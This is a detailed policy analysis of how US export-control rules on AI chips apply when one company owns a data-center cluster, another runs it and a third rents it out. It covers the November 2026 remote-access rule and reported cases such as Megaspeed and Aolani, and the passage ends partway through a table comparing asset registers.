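A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance so that suppliers can ship controlled goods to it without a separate licence each time. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a rule BIS published in the Federal Register in October 2024, extended this status to "end users who operate data centers".

An applicant had to describe its network, its service providers and the physical and electronic security at every site, and normally had to list its current and potential customers. The host country's government had to give the United States assurances about how the technology would be used. Once BIS had approved an operator, the twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald describe could cover much more than the number of chips, including when the chips arrived, who received them, how the operator was using its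 computing power and who its customers were.

N could have supplied most of this, but it would have needed contracts requiring information from H, which controls access to the building, and R, which knows the final customers. N would also have had to let US officials inspect the site, which is difficult to promise in someone else's building.

The programme restricted moving chips more than the EAR generally do. It allowed in-country transfers only when the same validated end user moved the items to another of its approved sites. Under the EAR's definition, however, a company that moves its chips and keeps using them as before has not made a transfer. BIS's wording therefore suggests that it sometimes treats a change of site as a transfer. For event 2, a company with any site-specific approval would be safer asking BIS before moving the servers.

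**The ownership test of January 2025.** BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, changed the programme by creating universal status, which let a company build data centers in most of the world, and national status. Applicants for either status had to own their computing capacity, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to companies that file export data. An owner that could not itself certify everything BIS wanted to know had to name the other entities involved in running the data center.

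This worked well enough for a cloud company that owned its chips and rented space from a host. The company could apply as the owner and name the host, which would be responsible for physical security. It worked badly for leased chips. N could have met the ownership test on the morning of event 1, when it still owned the chips, but on a plain reading it would have failed that afternoon. F would then have owned the chips, but national status was for data-center operators that owned their chips, and F operates nothing. A sale-leaseback, which the EAR don't treat as a transfer, could therefore have left the cluster without an obvious applicant.

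BIS may have preferred to count chips by owner because the rule capped how much computing power approved companies could place in different regions. Each chip normally has one legal owner but can have several renters, so this avoids counting it twice. The count would have been less useful for locating chips, since a company with national status could choose to have its corporate address listed instead of the data center's.

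The November rule formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. The universal and national categories and their ownership test depended on those regulations, so they should no longer apply. The 2024 programme is more likely to survive, because BIS created it in a separate rule three months before the AI Diffusion Rule. However, the November rule also amends the part of the EAR that contains the programme, so a company that wants to apply should check the current text first.

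If the programme continues in its 2024 form, it may matter more in Malaysia than before. BIS designed it for countries where advanced chips need a licence but which aren't under a US arms embargo, and Malaysia is now one of them. Approval would still depend on assurances from the Malaysian government, which says it doesn't know who is importing the chips.

### How far the duties follow a chip

BIS tells foreign companies that a US-origin item remains subject to the EAR however many times its holders resell, reexport or transfer it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule likewise applies to changes of use whether or not the company that now has the chip took part in the original export.

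Licence conditions don't reliably follow a chip when its owner changes. A licence authorises a particular transaction, and its holder must tell the other parties named on it which conditions apply to them. Some conditions bind the recipient, as in a January 2026 rule on chip licences for China, published in the Federal Register, which requires the ultimate consignee to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS can impose new conditions if the consignee later transfers the chips to a new end user under another licence, but it has no such opportunity if the consignee only sells the chips and leases them back.

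Suppose N had promised BIS that it would screen its customers. N would still be bound by that promise after event 1. F would not be a party to the licence, might never see it, and would have no duty under it to check that N kept the promise. If N then went bankrupt, the party that made the promise might no longer exist, though any replacement operator would probably need its own licence.

Record-keeping duties are narrower still. The EAR generally require companies to keep records of an export for five years, counted from the latest of the export, any later reexport or diversion that the company knows about, and the end of the transaction. The duty covers companies under US jurisdiction that took part in the transaction, and companies abroad only where another provision of the EAR requires them to keep records. It doesn't require each new holder to keep a history of the chip.

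Five years is also a common length for a chip lease. If a distributor shipped the servers to N in January 2024 and had no further involvement, the distributor could destroy its records in early 2029. F's lease to N, signed a few months after the delivery, might end that summer. The next lessee's lawyers would then ask for proof that the chips had reached Malaysia lawfully, and F would have it only if someone had asked N for copies at the time of the sale.

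## Reported cases in which the buyer on record was not the user

A company may be able to prove that its chips reached Malaysia lawfully without showing who has used them since. Reporters have traced two cases in which a Southeast Asian cloud company bought Nvidia chips and rented or planned to rent them to a Chinese technology company. Before the November 2026 rule, such rentals were generally lawful if the chips stayed outside China. Shipping the same chips to China without a licence was illegal, and two other cases involve buyers accused of trying to do that.

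### Megaspeed and its customers

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, much as N does in the Malaysian example. It was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until 7Road split it off in 2023. A Singaporean shell company bought Megaspeed that November, and Nvidia made Megaspeed a cloud partner four days later, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, more than any other company in Southeast Asia.

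The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) used Malaysian import records to trace part of the chain. Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, received more than 200 shipments worth nearly $2 billion between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres, a server company in California. Aivres is reportedly a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, but legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it was based in the United States.

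One import entry, from 27 June 2024, covers $25.4 million of servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips. It lists the names and addresses of Aivres and Speedmatrix, the server model and the airports, but no data center or customer. A reporter who went to the importer's address found a run-down shopfront with a construction company's sign. Megaspeed kept equipment elsewhere, in at least two technology parks in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

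Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, rented chips from Megaspeed, according to Thairath Online. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told The New York Times that most of its clients were Chinese. Neither account shows how many of the 136,000 chips any customer used. Nvidia defended the business as a small commercial cloud of a kind US export rules allowed.

If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary rather than a Singaporean company, its own purchases of the chips without a licence would have been illegal. Nvidia looked into this and concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. However, the human resources manager said that most of the directors were in China and seldom visited Singapore. Both statements could be true, because a company can have a Singaporean owner and make its decisions in Shanghai. The US licence requirement depends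 on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a list of shareholders in a register would not be enough to settle the question.

It is also unclear who paid for the chips. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, but its cash-flow statement showed less than $1 million spent on investing activities that year, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The statement may leave out purchases by subsidiaries, or suppliers and customers may have financed the equipment. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) refers to billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals. If customers made those prepayments, Megaspeed's bank statements might identify the users better than its purchase records.

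### Whether Megaspeed's chips are all still there

US investigators have also looked into whether Megaspeed sent some of the chips to China. In September 2024 a BIS official visited its data center in Malaysia, and people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. This worried officials because some companies show inspectors boxed equipment and then ship it elsewhere. The same people said officials had no conclusive evidence that Megaspeed had done this.

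Bloomberg later compared Megaspeed's imports with the chips running at its known data centers, and the two did not appear to match, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). But Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal shipments, and Nvidia said it had accounted for all the chips on site in its own inspections. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless many of the chips were in storage or at sites the reporters didn't know about.

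Electricity bills could help settle this. At 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, 136,000 chips would draw about 170 megawatts, and many of Megaspeed's chips were newer models that use more power than an H100. If the data centers' combined bills showed only a small fraction of that, most of the chips could not have been running there. The hosts or their electricity suppliers would have the figures.

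A joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the government's account of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

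Four months after putting Megaspeed on that list, Nvidia told The New York Times that it had found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months but didn't explain why. A supplier can reasonably stop selling to a customer under investigation without thinking it guilty. But a lender or host that relied on Nvidia's public comments would not have known about the ban.

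On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, its owner, Swiftdata, and Speedmatrix. Another was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba with business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not find that they had done so. No charges against Megaspeed were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

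Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied any diversion (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout. Singapore is investigating it under Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that Singapore helps with American checks (IANS, 2026, *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit*).

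Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count alone would leave doubt, because Megaspeed is paying for it and could have bought or borrowed other chips. The firm could reduce that doubt by comparing the serial numbers it finds with those on the sellers' packing lists, but it would still need Megaspeed's contracts and usage logs to identify the users.

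### ByteDance's planned use of Aolani's chips

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with a cloud company called Aolani to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Aolani is based in Singapore, according to *ByteDance Gains Access To NVIDIA Blackwell-Powered AI Chips* (Law, 2026). Reuters reported in *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) that Aolani was buying the servers from Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed, and that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went ahead.

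The systems would contain about 36,000 chips, or 72 per system. That matches a standard Nvidia rack, so a "system" here is a whole cabinet of servers. As with Lambda's contract, some reports confuse the units. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) refers to 500 GPUs in one sentence and 36,000 in the next. The chip model is also uncertain, since the Reuters article names the B200 but the line under its headline names the newer B300.

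Aolani told The Wall Street Journal that it was operating about $100 million of hardware, so the plan would have made it roughly 25 times larger. A supplier would have good reason to ask who would use so many new chips, and a lender would almost certainly ask before financing them. The supplier and lender might therefore have learned about ByteDance before any government did, although the reports don't establish what Aivres knew.

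This case is simpler than Megaspeed's because nobody in these reports alleges that the chips left Malaysia. The reports describe a plan and don't establish that ByteDance ever used all 36,000 chips. If it did, the legal position has since changed. Even if each chip scored only as high as an H100, 36,000 of them would total about 570 million TPP, nearly fifty times the threshold in the November rule. BIS gave data centers already serving Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a licence.

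### When the chips themselves are meant for China

In January 2025 Hao Global ordered 300 Nvidia baseboards, circuit boards that each carry eight GPUs, from the computer maker Lenovo. The $55.6 million order was for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that Hao Global's owner, Alan Hsu, falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the chips when Hsu tried to export them through Atlanta in February. Hsu later pleaded guilty to smuggling.

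Lenovo had asked who the end user was and got a worthless answer. The payments were more informative. Another company, Fortune Global, wired $1.5 million to Hao Global two days before Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of exactly that amount. Hao Global's bank could have noticed the match, but Lenovo would have seen only a payment from its customer. The transfer doesn't identify the final user either, but an investigator would have known from it whom to question next.

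The larger Super Micro case is still unproved. US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the company worked with an unnamed Southeast Asian firm to divert servers to China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the firm as Bangkok-based OBON and reported that Alibaba was one of several end customers for servers worth billions of dollars. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that its data centers had never used banned Nvidia chips.

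Alibaba therefore appears in reports of both a rental that the rules allowed at the time and an alleged smuggling scheme. A reader told only that Alibaba "obtained" Nvidia chips through a Southeast Asian company can't tell which of the two is meant.

In late 2024 Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to an earlier report cited by Fortune (2025). This is a sensible way to look for smuggling, since a company that has shipped its servers to China will have trouble producing them. But Aolani could pass the same check while ByteDance used all of its servers, because Aolani would still have them.

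### Which record would have named the user

The table compares the four cases. None of the reports describes an equipment lease, so the entries for title assume that the buyer owned the chips.

| | Megaspeed | Aolani | Hao Global | OBON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller** | Aivres, for most Malaysian shipments | Aivres | Lenovo | Super Micro |
| **Buyer on record** | Speedmatrix, its subsidiary | Aolani | Hao Global | OBON, allegedly |
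| **Likely title holder** | Megaspeed or Speedmatrix | Aolani | Hao Global, if the sale had gone through | Unclear |
| **Host** | Data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia | Unnamed data centers in Malaysia | None known | None known |
| **Quantity** | About 136,000 chips imported | About 36,000 chips planned | 2,400 chips ordered | Servers worth billions of dollars |
| **Reported user** | Alibaba and others, by renting | ByteDance, by renting | Unknown | Several customers, allegedly including Alibaba |
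| **Best record of the user** | Customer contracts | Customer contract | Onward sale and delivery papers | Onward sale and delivery papers |
| **Who held it** | Megaspeed and its customers | Aolani and ByteDance | Hao Global and its buyers | OBON, the brokers and their buyers |
| **Status** | Rental lawful at the time; diversion suspected and denied | Rental lawful when reported | Guilty plea | Alleged; Alibaba denies involvement |

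An accurate sales invoice would not have named Alibaba or ByteDance, because neither bought the chips. Nvidia's own invoices were even further removed from the user, because Nvidia sold to Aivres, which sold to Speedmatrix. That may be why investigators asked Nvidia about both direct and indirect sales. Nvidia could help them trace the chips as far as Megaspeed, but they would have needed Megaspeed's records to trace them further.

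An export-control officer would first check the *export filing*, which names the ultimate consignee. Speedmatrix and Aolani did receive the servers, so their suppliers could have filled in the form correctly without mentioning a Chinese company. Hao Global's filing would have been false if Hsu had repeated in it what he told Lenovo. An official comparing the two forms would see a Southeast Asian company on each and could not tell from them which one was false.

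A lease might have helped if a finance company had owned the servers, because any lenders relying on ByteDance's contract for repayment would probably have kept a copy of it.

The *host's log* would have listed Megaspeed or Aolani as the tenant, and remote users would not have appeared in it. Users who visit a data center in person may leave a record. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data. They reportedly used Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers to build AI models that they planned to take home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report. If the engineers entered the data centers, visitor records could have included their names, although a guard might have written down only the tenant they were visiting.

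That leaves the *customer contract*, which only the cloud company and its customer necessarily had. Even the contract might have named an unfamiliar subsidiary. If Apex had signed Megaspeed's contract, for example, the customer would have been a company registered in Singapore, and a reader would have had to look up its parent to find Alibaba. The New York Times learned about Megaspeed's customers from an employee, and The Wall Street Journal relied on people familiar with ByteDance's plan. Neither newspaper got the customers' names from public filings.

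### How common these arrangements are

The reports show that Chinese companies did use chips abroad, and that a single deal could involve tens of thousands of chips. They can't be used to estimate what share of Southeast Asia's chips were used this way, because journalists investigate large buyers with unusual histories. Megaspeed was the region's largest buyer and a former arm of a Chinese company. A well-known cloud company that rented 500 chips to a Chinese customer would be much less likely to make the news.

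The evidence is also uneven between countries. Reporters could trace Megaspeed partly because they could get shipment records from Malaysia and Indonesia. A similar company in a country with confidential customs data would be harder to find. The two rental cases are not fully independent, since Aivres supplied both, and they may reflect the practices of one seller's customers more than those of the whole industry.

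Speedmatrix's imports, nearly $2 billion of equipment in a year, give a rough measure of Megaspeed's size. They equaled less than 2% of Nvidia's data-center sales, which The New York Times put at about $115 billion for the previous year. This share is not a reliable estimate of Chinese rentals, because some of Megaspeed's chips may have served other customers or nobody at all, and other cloud companies also rented to Chinese firms.

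Criminal cases provide a firmer count of alleged smuggling, but they don't show how often it happens, because the count depends on how many investigators were looking and what they managed to prove. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Commerce and Justice departments. No comparable count exists for lawful rentals, because cloud companies generally had no duty to report Chinese customers.

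## The 2026 US rule on remote access and the duties it places on each layer

Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence before a data center abroad gives Chinese companies access to a large number of advanced chips. It is less clear who must apply when one company owns the chips, another runs them and a third rents them out.

BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to public comment afterwards. Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and comment. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

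Two parts of the rule matter for N's cluster. Section 744.24 applies to data centers in any foreign country, depending on who uses the chips. A separate licence requirement covers chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

### What section 744.24 covers

A company needs a licence under section 744.24 to export, reexport or transfer items within a foreign country if all of the following are true:

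1. The items are advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or related software and technology.
2. They will serve a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, directly or indirectly, to or for certain companies.
3. Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.
4. The company making the shipment or transfer knows this at the time.

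In the Federal Register text, BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", so the rule applies to a Malaysian data center if its customers are Chinese. It also applies if a customer is registered in Singapore but its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Johnson describes the rule more narrowly, as restricting sales to data centers in embargoed countries.

The word "indirectly" extends the rule to resellers such as R. "For" seems to cover a cloud company that runs a Chinese customer's job itself and sends back the results, even if the customer never logs in. The threshold is harder to apply to a chatbot that runs on 1,000 chips and answers questions from around the world, including some from Chinese companies.

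Companies can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't use this exemption when they know of a prohibited use. In that case, H100s in a server assembled in Malaysia would still fall under the rule.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. But N would have to tell a Chinese customer that a US agency must approve the rental first, and the customer might prefer a provider that uses Chinese chips.

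### Event 4: R signs a customer with a Chinese parent

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Multiplying by eight bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The total is 11,984,824 TPP for 757 chips and 12,000,656 for 758, so the 758th chip passes the threshold. N would reach it partway through the 95th of its 128 eight-chip servers.

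The table assumes that all the chips are in H's building unless otherwise noted, and that the companies involved know who the customers are.

| Who gets the chips | Total TPP | Does someone need a licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| R's Chinese customer rents 256 chips | 4.1 million | No |
| R's Chinese customer rents 800 chips | 12.7 million | Yes |
| One Chinese company rents 400 chips from R and 400 from another reseller | 12.7 million | Yes |
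| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 chips each, from different resellers | 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together | Yes, if BIS adds the customers together |
| R's Chinese customer rents 400 chips here and 400 in a linked data center | 12.7 million | Yes |

It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them are enough, and they would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks with room to spare.

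TPP measures speed, and the threshold doesn't appear to depend on how long a rental lasts. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s for a day would exceed it, while one that rents 757 for five years would not, although it could do about 1,800 times as much computing. A limit on speed is easier to check because nobody has to add up months of usage, but it is a poor measure of how much a customer can do with the chips.

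### Whose customers count, and who adds them up

BIS's explanation of the rule supports two readings of how to total computing power. One passage refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests a separate total for each customer. Others refer to "companies", which suggests one total for all of them. Among the law firms, Morrison Foerster uses "companies", while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses "an entity". The phrase "aggregate TPP" fits both readings, because each involves adding together the TPP of multiple chips.

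Counting each customer separately fits the aim of stopping a company from training a powerful model, since two unrelated startups with 400 chips each can't normally pool them. But counting them together makes it harder for one buyer to stay under the threshold by using several names. Until BIS clarifies this, N would be safer using the combined total, which is never lower. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues that companies should consider commenting on.

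Someone also has to calculate the sum. If two resellers rent 400 chips each from N and pass them on to Chinese customers, neither may know that the other exists. N knows about both resellers but perhaps not about their customers. N could limit each reseller to 378 chips for customers with parents in listed countries, which would keep the total from exceeding 756 without N needing customers' names. The limit works only if the resellers check their customers' parents and report honestly.

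N can't count other tenants' chips, though. The threshold applies to a data center, and N's servers fill only part of H's building. Suppose N's resellers provide 400 chips to Chinese companies and another neocloud in the building provides 400 more. If "data center" means the building, the 800 chips exceed the limit. H is the only company that has contracts with both neoclouds, but it doesn't know who uses either cluster. If "data center" means the equipment that one operator runs, both neoclouds are well below the limit.

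The threshold can also cover several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. An ordinary internet connection between two sites presumably isn't enough. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to customers from listed countries.

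That advice shows a limit of the rule. If N ran two unlinked data centers, it could apparently rent 700 chips to the same Chinese company at each, for a total of 22 million TPP, without a licence. The split would hinder a large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange results. It would matter much less if the customer wanted to run finished models for the public, because each site could handle its share of the requests.

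### Chips that are already installed

In event 4, the rule treats the start of a large service to Chinese companies as a change in the chips' end use, which can be an in-country transfer even though no chip moves. This applies even though N's supplier sold the chips lawfully for other customers, and even if the company now holding them took no part in that sale. A replacement operator that took over N's cluster after a default would therefore have to check the customers it inherited.

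Services already above the threshold when BIS published the rule get a transition period. Their data centers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because the wording requires them to obtain the licence, applying by that date may not be enough.

If R had begun renting 800 chips to a Chinese company in October 2026, it could apparently continue while N or R sought the licence. If R instead signed the customer in December, someone would need the licence before the customer got access to the 758th chip. A customer that was renting 700 chips in October and wanted 100 more in December would probably count as a new case, because its earlier rental was below the threshold.

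The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on recommendations, but it wouldn't cover ByteDance's work on general AI models.

A Chinese retailer could rent 800 H100s for product recommendations and switch them overnight to training a language model. If it had rented the servers as bare metal, the provider, N, would have trouble noticing the switch. N could require the customer to certify what it runs and to give notice of any change. A more cautious provider might offer only virtual machines or ready-made recommendation software, which would give it more control over the customer's work.

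### What each company may have to do

BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those customers, directly or through other companies. The licence test is narrower and depends on where a company is headquartered. A Singapore company with a large Chinese investor might raise concerns in N's checks but still not count toward the 12 million TPP.

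When an existing data center starts serving Chinese companies, BIS says that the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer may need a licence. This list is hard to apply to N's cluster. The word "owner" could mean F, which owns the chips, or H, if it owns the building. "Operator" could mean N, which runs the cluster, or H, which runs the site. The last item on the list helps somewhat, because it suggests that an owner or operator needs a licence only if it takes part in the transfer.

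| Company | Likely duty under section 744.24 | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Get a licence before the sale if it knows the chips will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Which customers N will sign later |
| F | Probably none, unless it takes part in a transfer knowing about the use | Who N's and R's customers are |
| H | Check its tenants; possibly more if BIS treats it as the operator | What the servers do and for whom |
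| N | Check its customers and get a licence before passing the threshold | R's customers, unless R identifies them |
| R | Check its customers, and perhaps apply for the licence itself | How many chips other resellers provide |

The table omits the Chinese customer because BIS places the licence duty on its suppliers. Yet the customer may be the only company that knows how many chips it rents across all its providers. N could ask the customer for that total and make a false answer grounds for cutting off access, but only if N or R deals with the customer directly.

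N is the most practical party to apply for the licence in event 4, because it can stop the service and demand information from R before giving R any servers. If R rents 800 chips as bare metal and chooses all their users, R may be the party making the transfer, but N still has reason to confirm that R holds a licence.

### Licences for Malaysia and four other countries

The destination requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement applies even without Chinese customers and below 12 million TPP, so a small shipment of H100s to a Malaysian university would normally need a licence.

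Companies are excluded if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the company must be the ultimate consignee or the end user, and the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report the transaction. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly and seems to expect the US-headquartered companies to file them. A US cloud company that ships its own chips to its Malaysian data center would have to report under either account. If it bought the chips from a separate exporter, the exporter would have to report under Morrison Foerster's account.

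The exclusion works well for a US cloud company that receives its chips and runs them. It is less certain when a US company has only one of the roles in the Malaysian example:

| The US-headquartered company | Would the exclusion apply to chips sent to Malaysia? |
|---|---|
| N, which leases and runs the chips | Yes, if the supplier meets the reporting condition |
| F, which only owns them | Probably not, because N receives and runs them |
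| H, which only houses them | Probably not, because it receives them on N's behalf |
| A customer that rents a few chips from a Malaysian N | Probably not |
| A customer that rents the whole cluster from a Malaysian N | Only if BIS accepts that the customer is the end user |

Delaware registration wouldn't be enough for F either, because the test depends on headquarters and an SPV may have no office of its own. If a US asset manager owned F, F could cite a US parent. But it would still have to show that it was the ultimate consignee or end user, and collecting rent on the chips is weak evidence of either.

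The last row of the table matters to neoclouds that supply companies such as Microsoft. A Malaysian neocloud that had leased its entire cluster to a US customer would like to call that customer the end user to avoid the licence. But if the customer was the end user, replacing it with a Malaysian company when the contract ended would be a transfer that needed a licence, even though the neocloud had run the cluster all along.

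The exclusion also depends on N's ownership, which can change after delivery. If a Malaysian company bought N's US parent, the chips would keep the same operator and customers. The EAR's definition of a transfer might not cover the takeover, although N could no longer receive new chips under the exclusion. BIS would have reason to ask about changes in N's ownership whenever N sought more chips.

Section 744.24 still applies to a company that qualifies. A US-headquartered N could receive its chips in Malaysia without a licence for that destination but still need a licence to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company.

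The licence applications and exclusion reports should give BIS more information about new shipments to these countries than it had before, but they won't by themselves show what happens to the chips later. For example, N could sell its chips to F under a sale-leaseback without a transfer, so BIS might continue to associate the chips with N and never learn about F.

### The government's reasons and the dispute over past rentals

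BIS argues that rented chips can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A model is as capable when trained on a rented chip as on one the developer owns. BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, and it calls the new control "a logical extension". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

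Renting still differs somewhat from owning, because N can cut off a customer that breaks its contract, while a chip is hard to recover once it reaches China. This gives the United States some reason to prefer rentals to smuggling, and BIS allows rentals below the threshold or under licence.

BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This doesn't make the rule invalid, but BIS's staff will have to explain and enforce definitions that other officials drafted. The outside drafting might also be one reason why the rule describes customers inconsistently.

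The dispute over past rentals is about whether some of them already needed a licence. Companies can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which said that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. They can also cite the transition period, because BIS threatens existing services with future restrictions instead of calling them violations.

An older rule may already cover some rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that a licence requirement introduced in November 2023 covers chips "for" Chinese-headquartered entities, even outside China. If a supplier sent 1,000 chips to a Malaysian cloud company so that one Chinese company could rent them all, the bureau might argue that the chips were for the Chinese company from the beginning. The argument is stronger for a cluster built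 for one Chinese customer than for an ordinary cloud that signed one later.

"Until further notice", the same guidance does not require "bona fide" data-center operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips, provided their activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR. This gave companies like N and H some reassurance. The outcome of the dispute also matters to hosts and financiers, because General Prohibition 10 could apply to them if they knew that an original shipment had lacked a required licence.

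### Objections about knowledge and enforcement

A supplier can ask N who its customers are, but it can't predict whom R will sign next year. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the sale, so an honest supplier has not broken it if the answer later changes. The duty then shifts to companies closer to the user, though perhaps none of them knows enough. R knows its own customer but not the data center's total capacity, which N may know without knowing who the customers are. If one of R's customers lies about its parent, N and R could exceed the threshold without the knowledge that would make them liable.

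BIS can reply that deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge here, as it does under General Prohibition 10. N would be taking a serious risk if it rented 800 chips to R without asking whom they were for. This reply is persuasive for N and R, which can refuse access until they get an answer, but weaker for H and F, whose contracts may give them no right to ask.

Detection is harder because the chips stay in H's building when R signs a Chinese customer, and no customs form records the change. BIS would need contracts and usage logs, which may be in a country that has no duty to collect them for BIS. A provider that keeps its Chinese customers just below the threshold would also need good records to prove it.

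The government's main leverage is that data centers want more American chips. It can refuse later licences or put a company on the Entity List, and BIS says it may also impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should matter to a growing neocloud, but much less to a company that has all the chips it wants and plans to close when they wear out.

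Governments in the region have reasons to cooperate, but they also have their own companies to consider. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that two Singapore ministries said they did not condone companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. The ministries were also asking affected companies what the rule would do to their business.

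### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would take a more direct approach. It would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate remote access as well as shipments and transfers. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The current bill will also lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

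The November rule doesn't depend on the bill, because BIS wrote section 744.24 as a control on what happens to chips. But an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country, so the section doesn't reach a data center in Texas that rents its chips to a Chinese company. A foreign data center might also challenge BIS's view that signing a new customer counts as transferring a chip. The bill would give BIS firmer authority in both situations, though N would still have to find out who R's customers were.

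## How registers of aircraft, ships, vehicles and radioactive sources handle split roles

Long before anyone leased an AI chip, banks and leasing companies owned aircraft and ships that other companies operated. Governments have therefore had decades to decide whom a register should name, and their answers differ across four working registers.

| Register | Name on the register | Who has to report | Deadline |
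|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | The legal owner | The new owner after a sale; usually the lessee when a large aircraft is leased | Before the new owner flies it; within 24 hours of signing a lease |
| Ships on international voyages | The owner, the managing company and any bareboat charterer (a company that leases the ship without a crew) | The managing company or the ship's master | Without delay; the ship's flag state then has up to three months to update the record |
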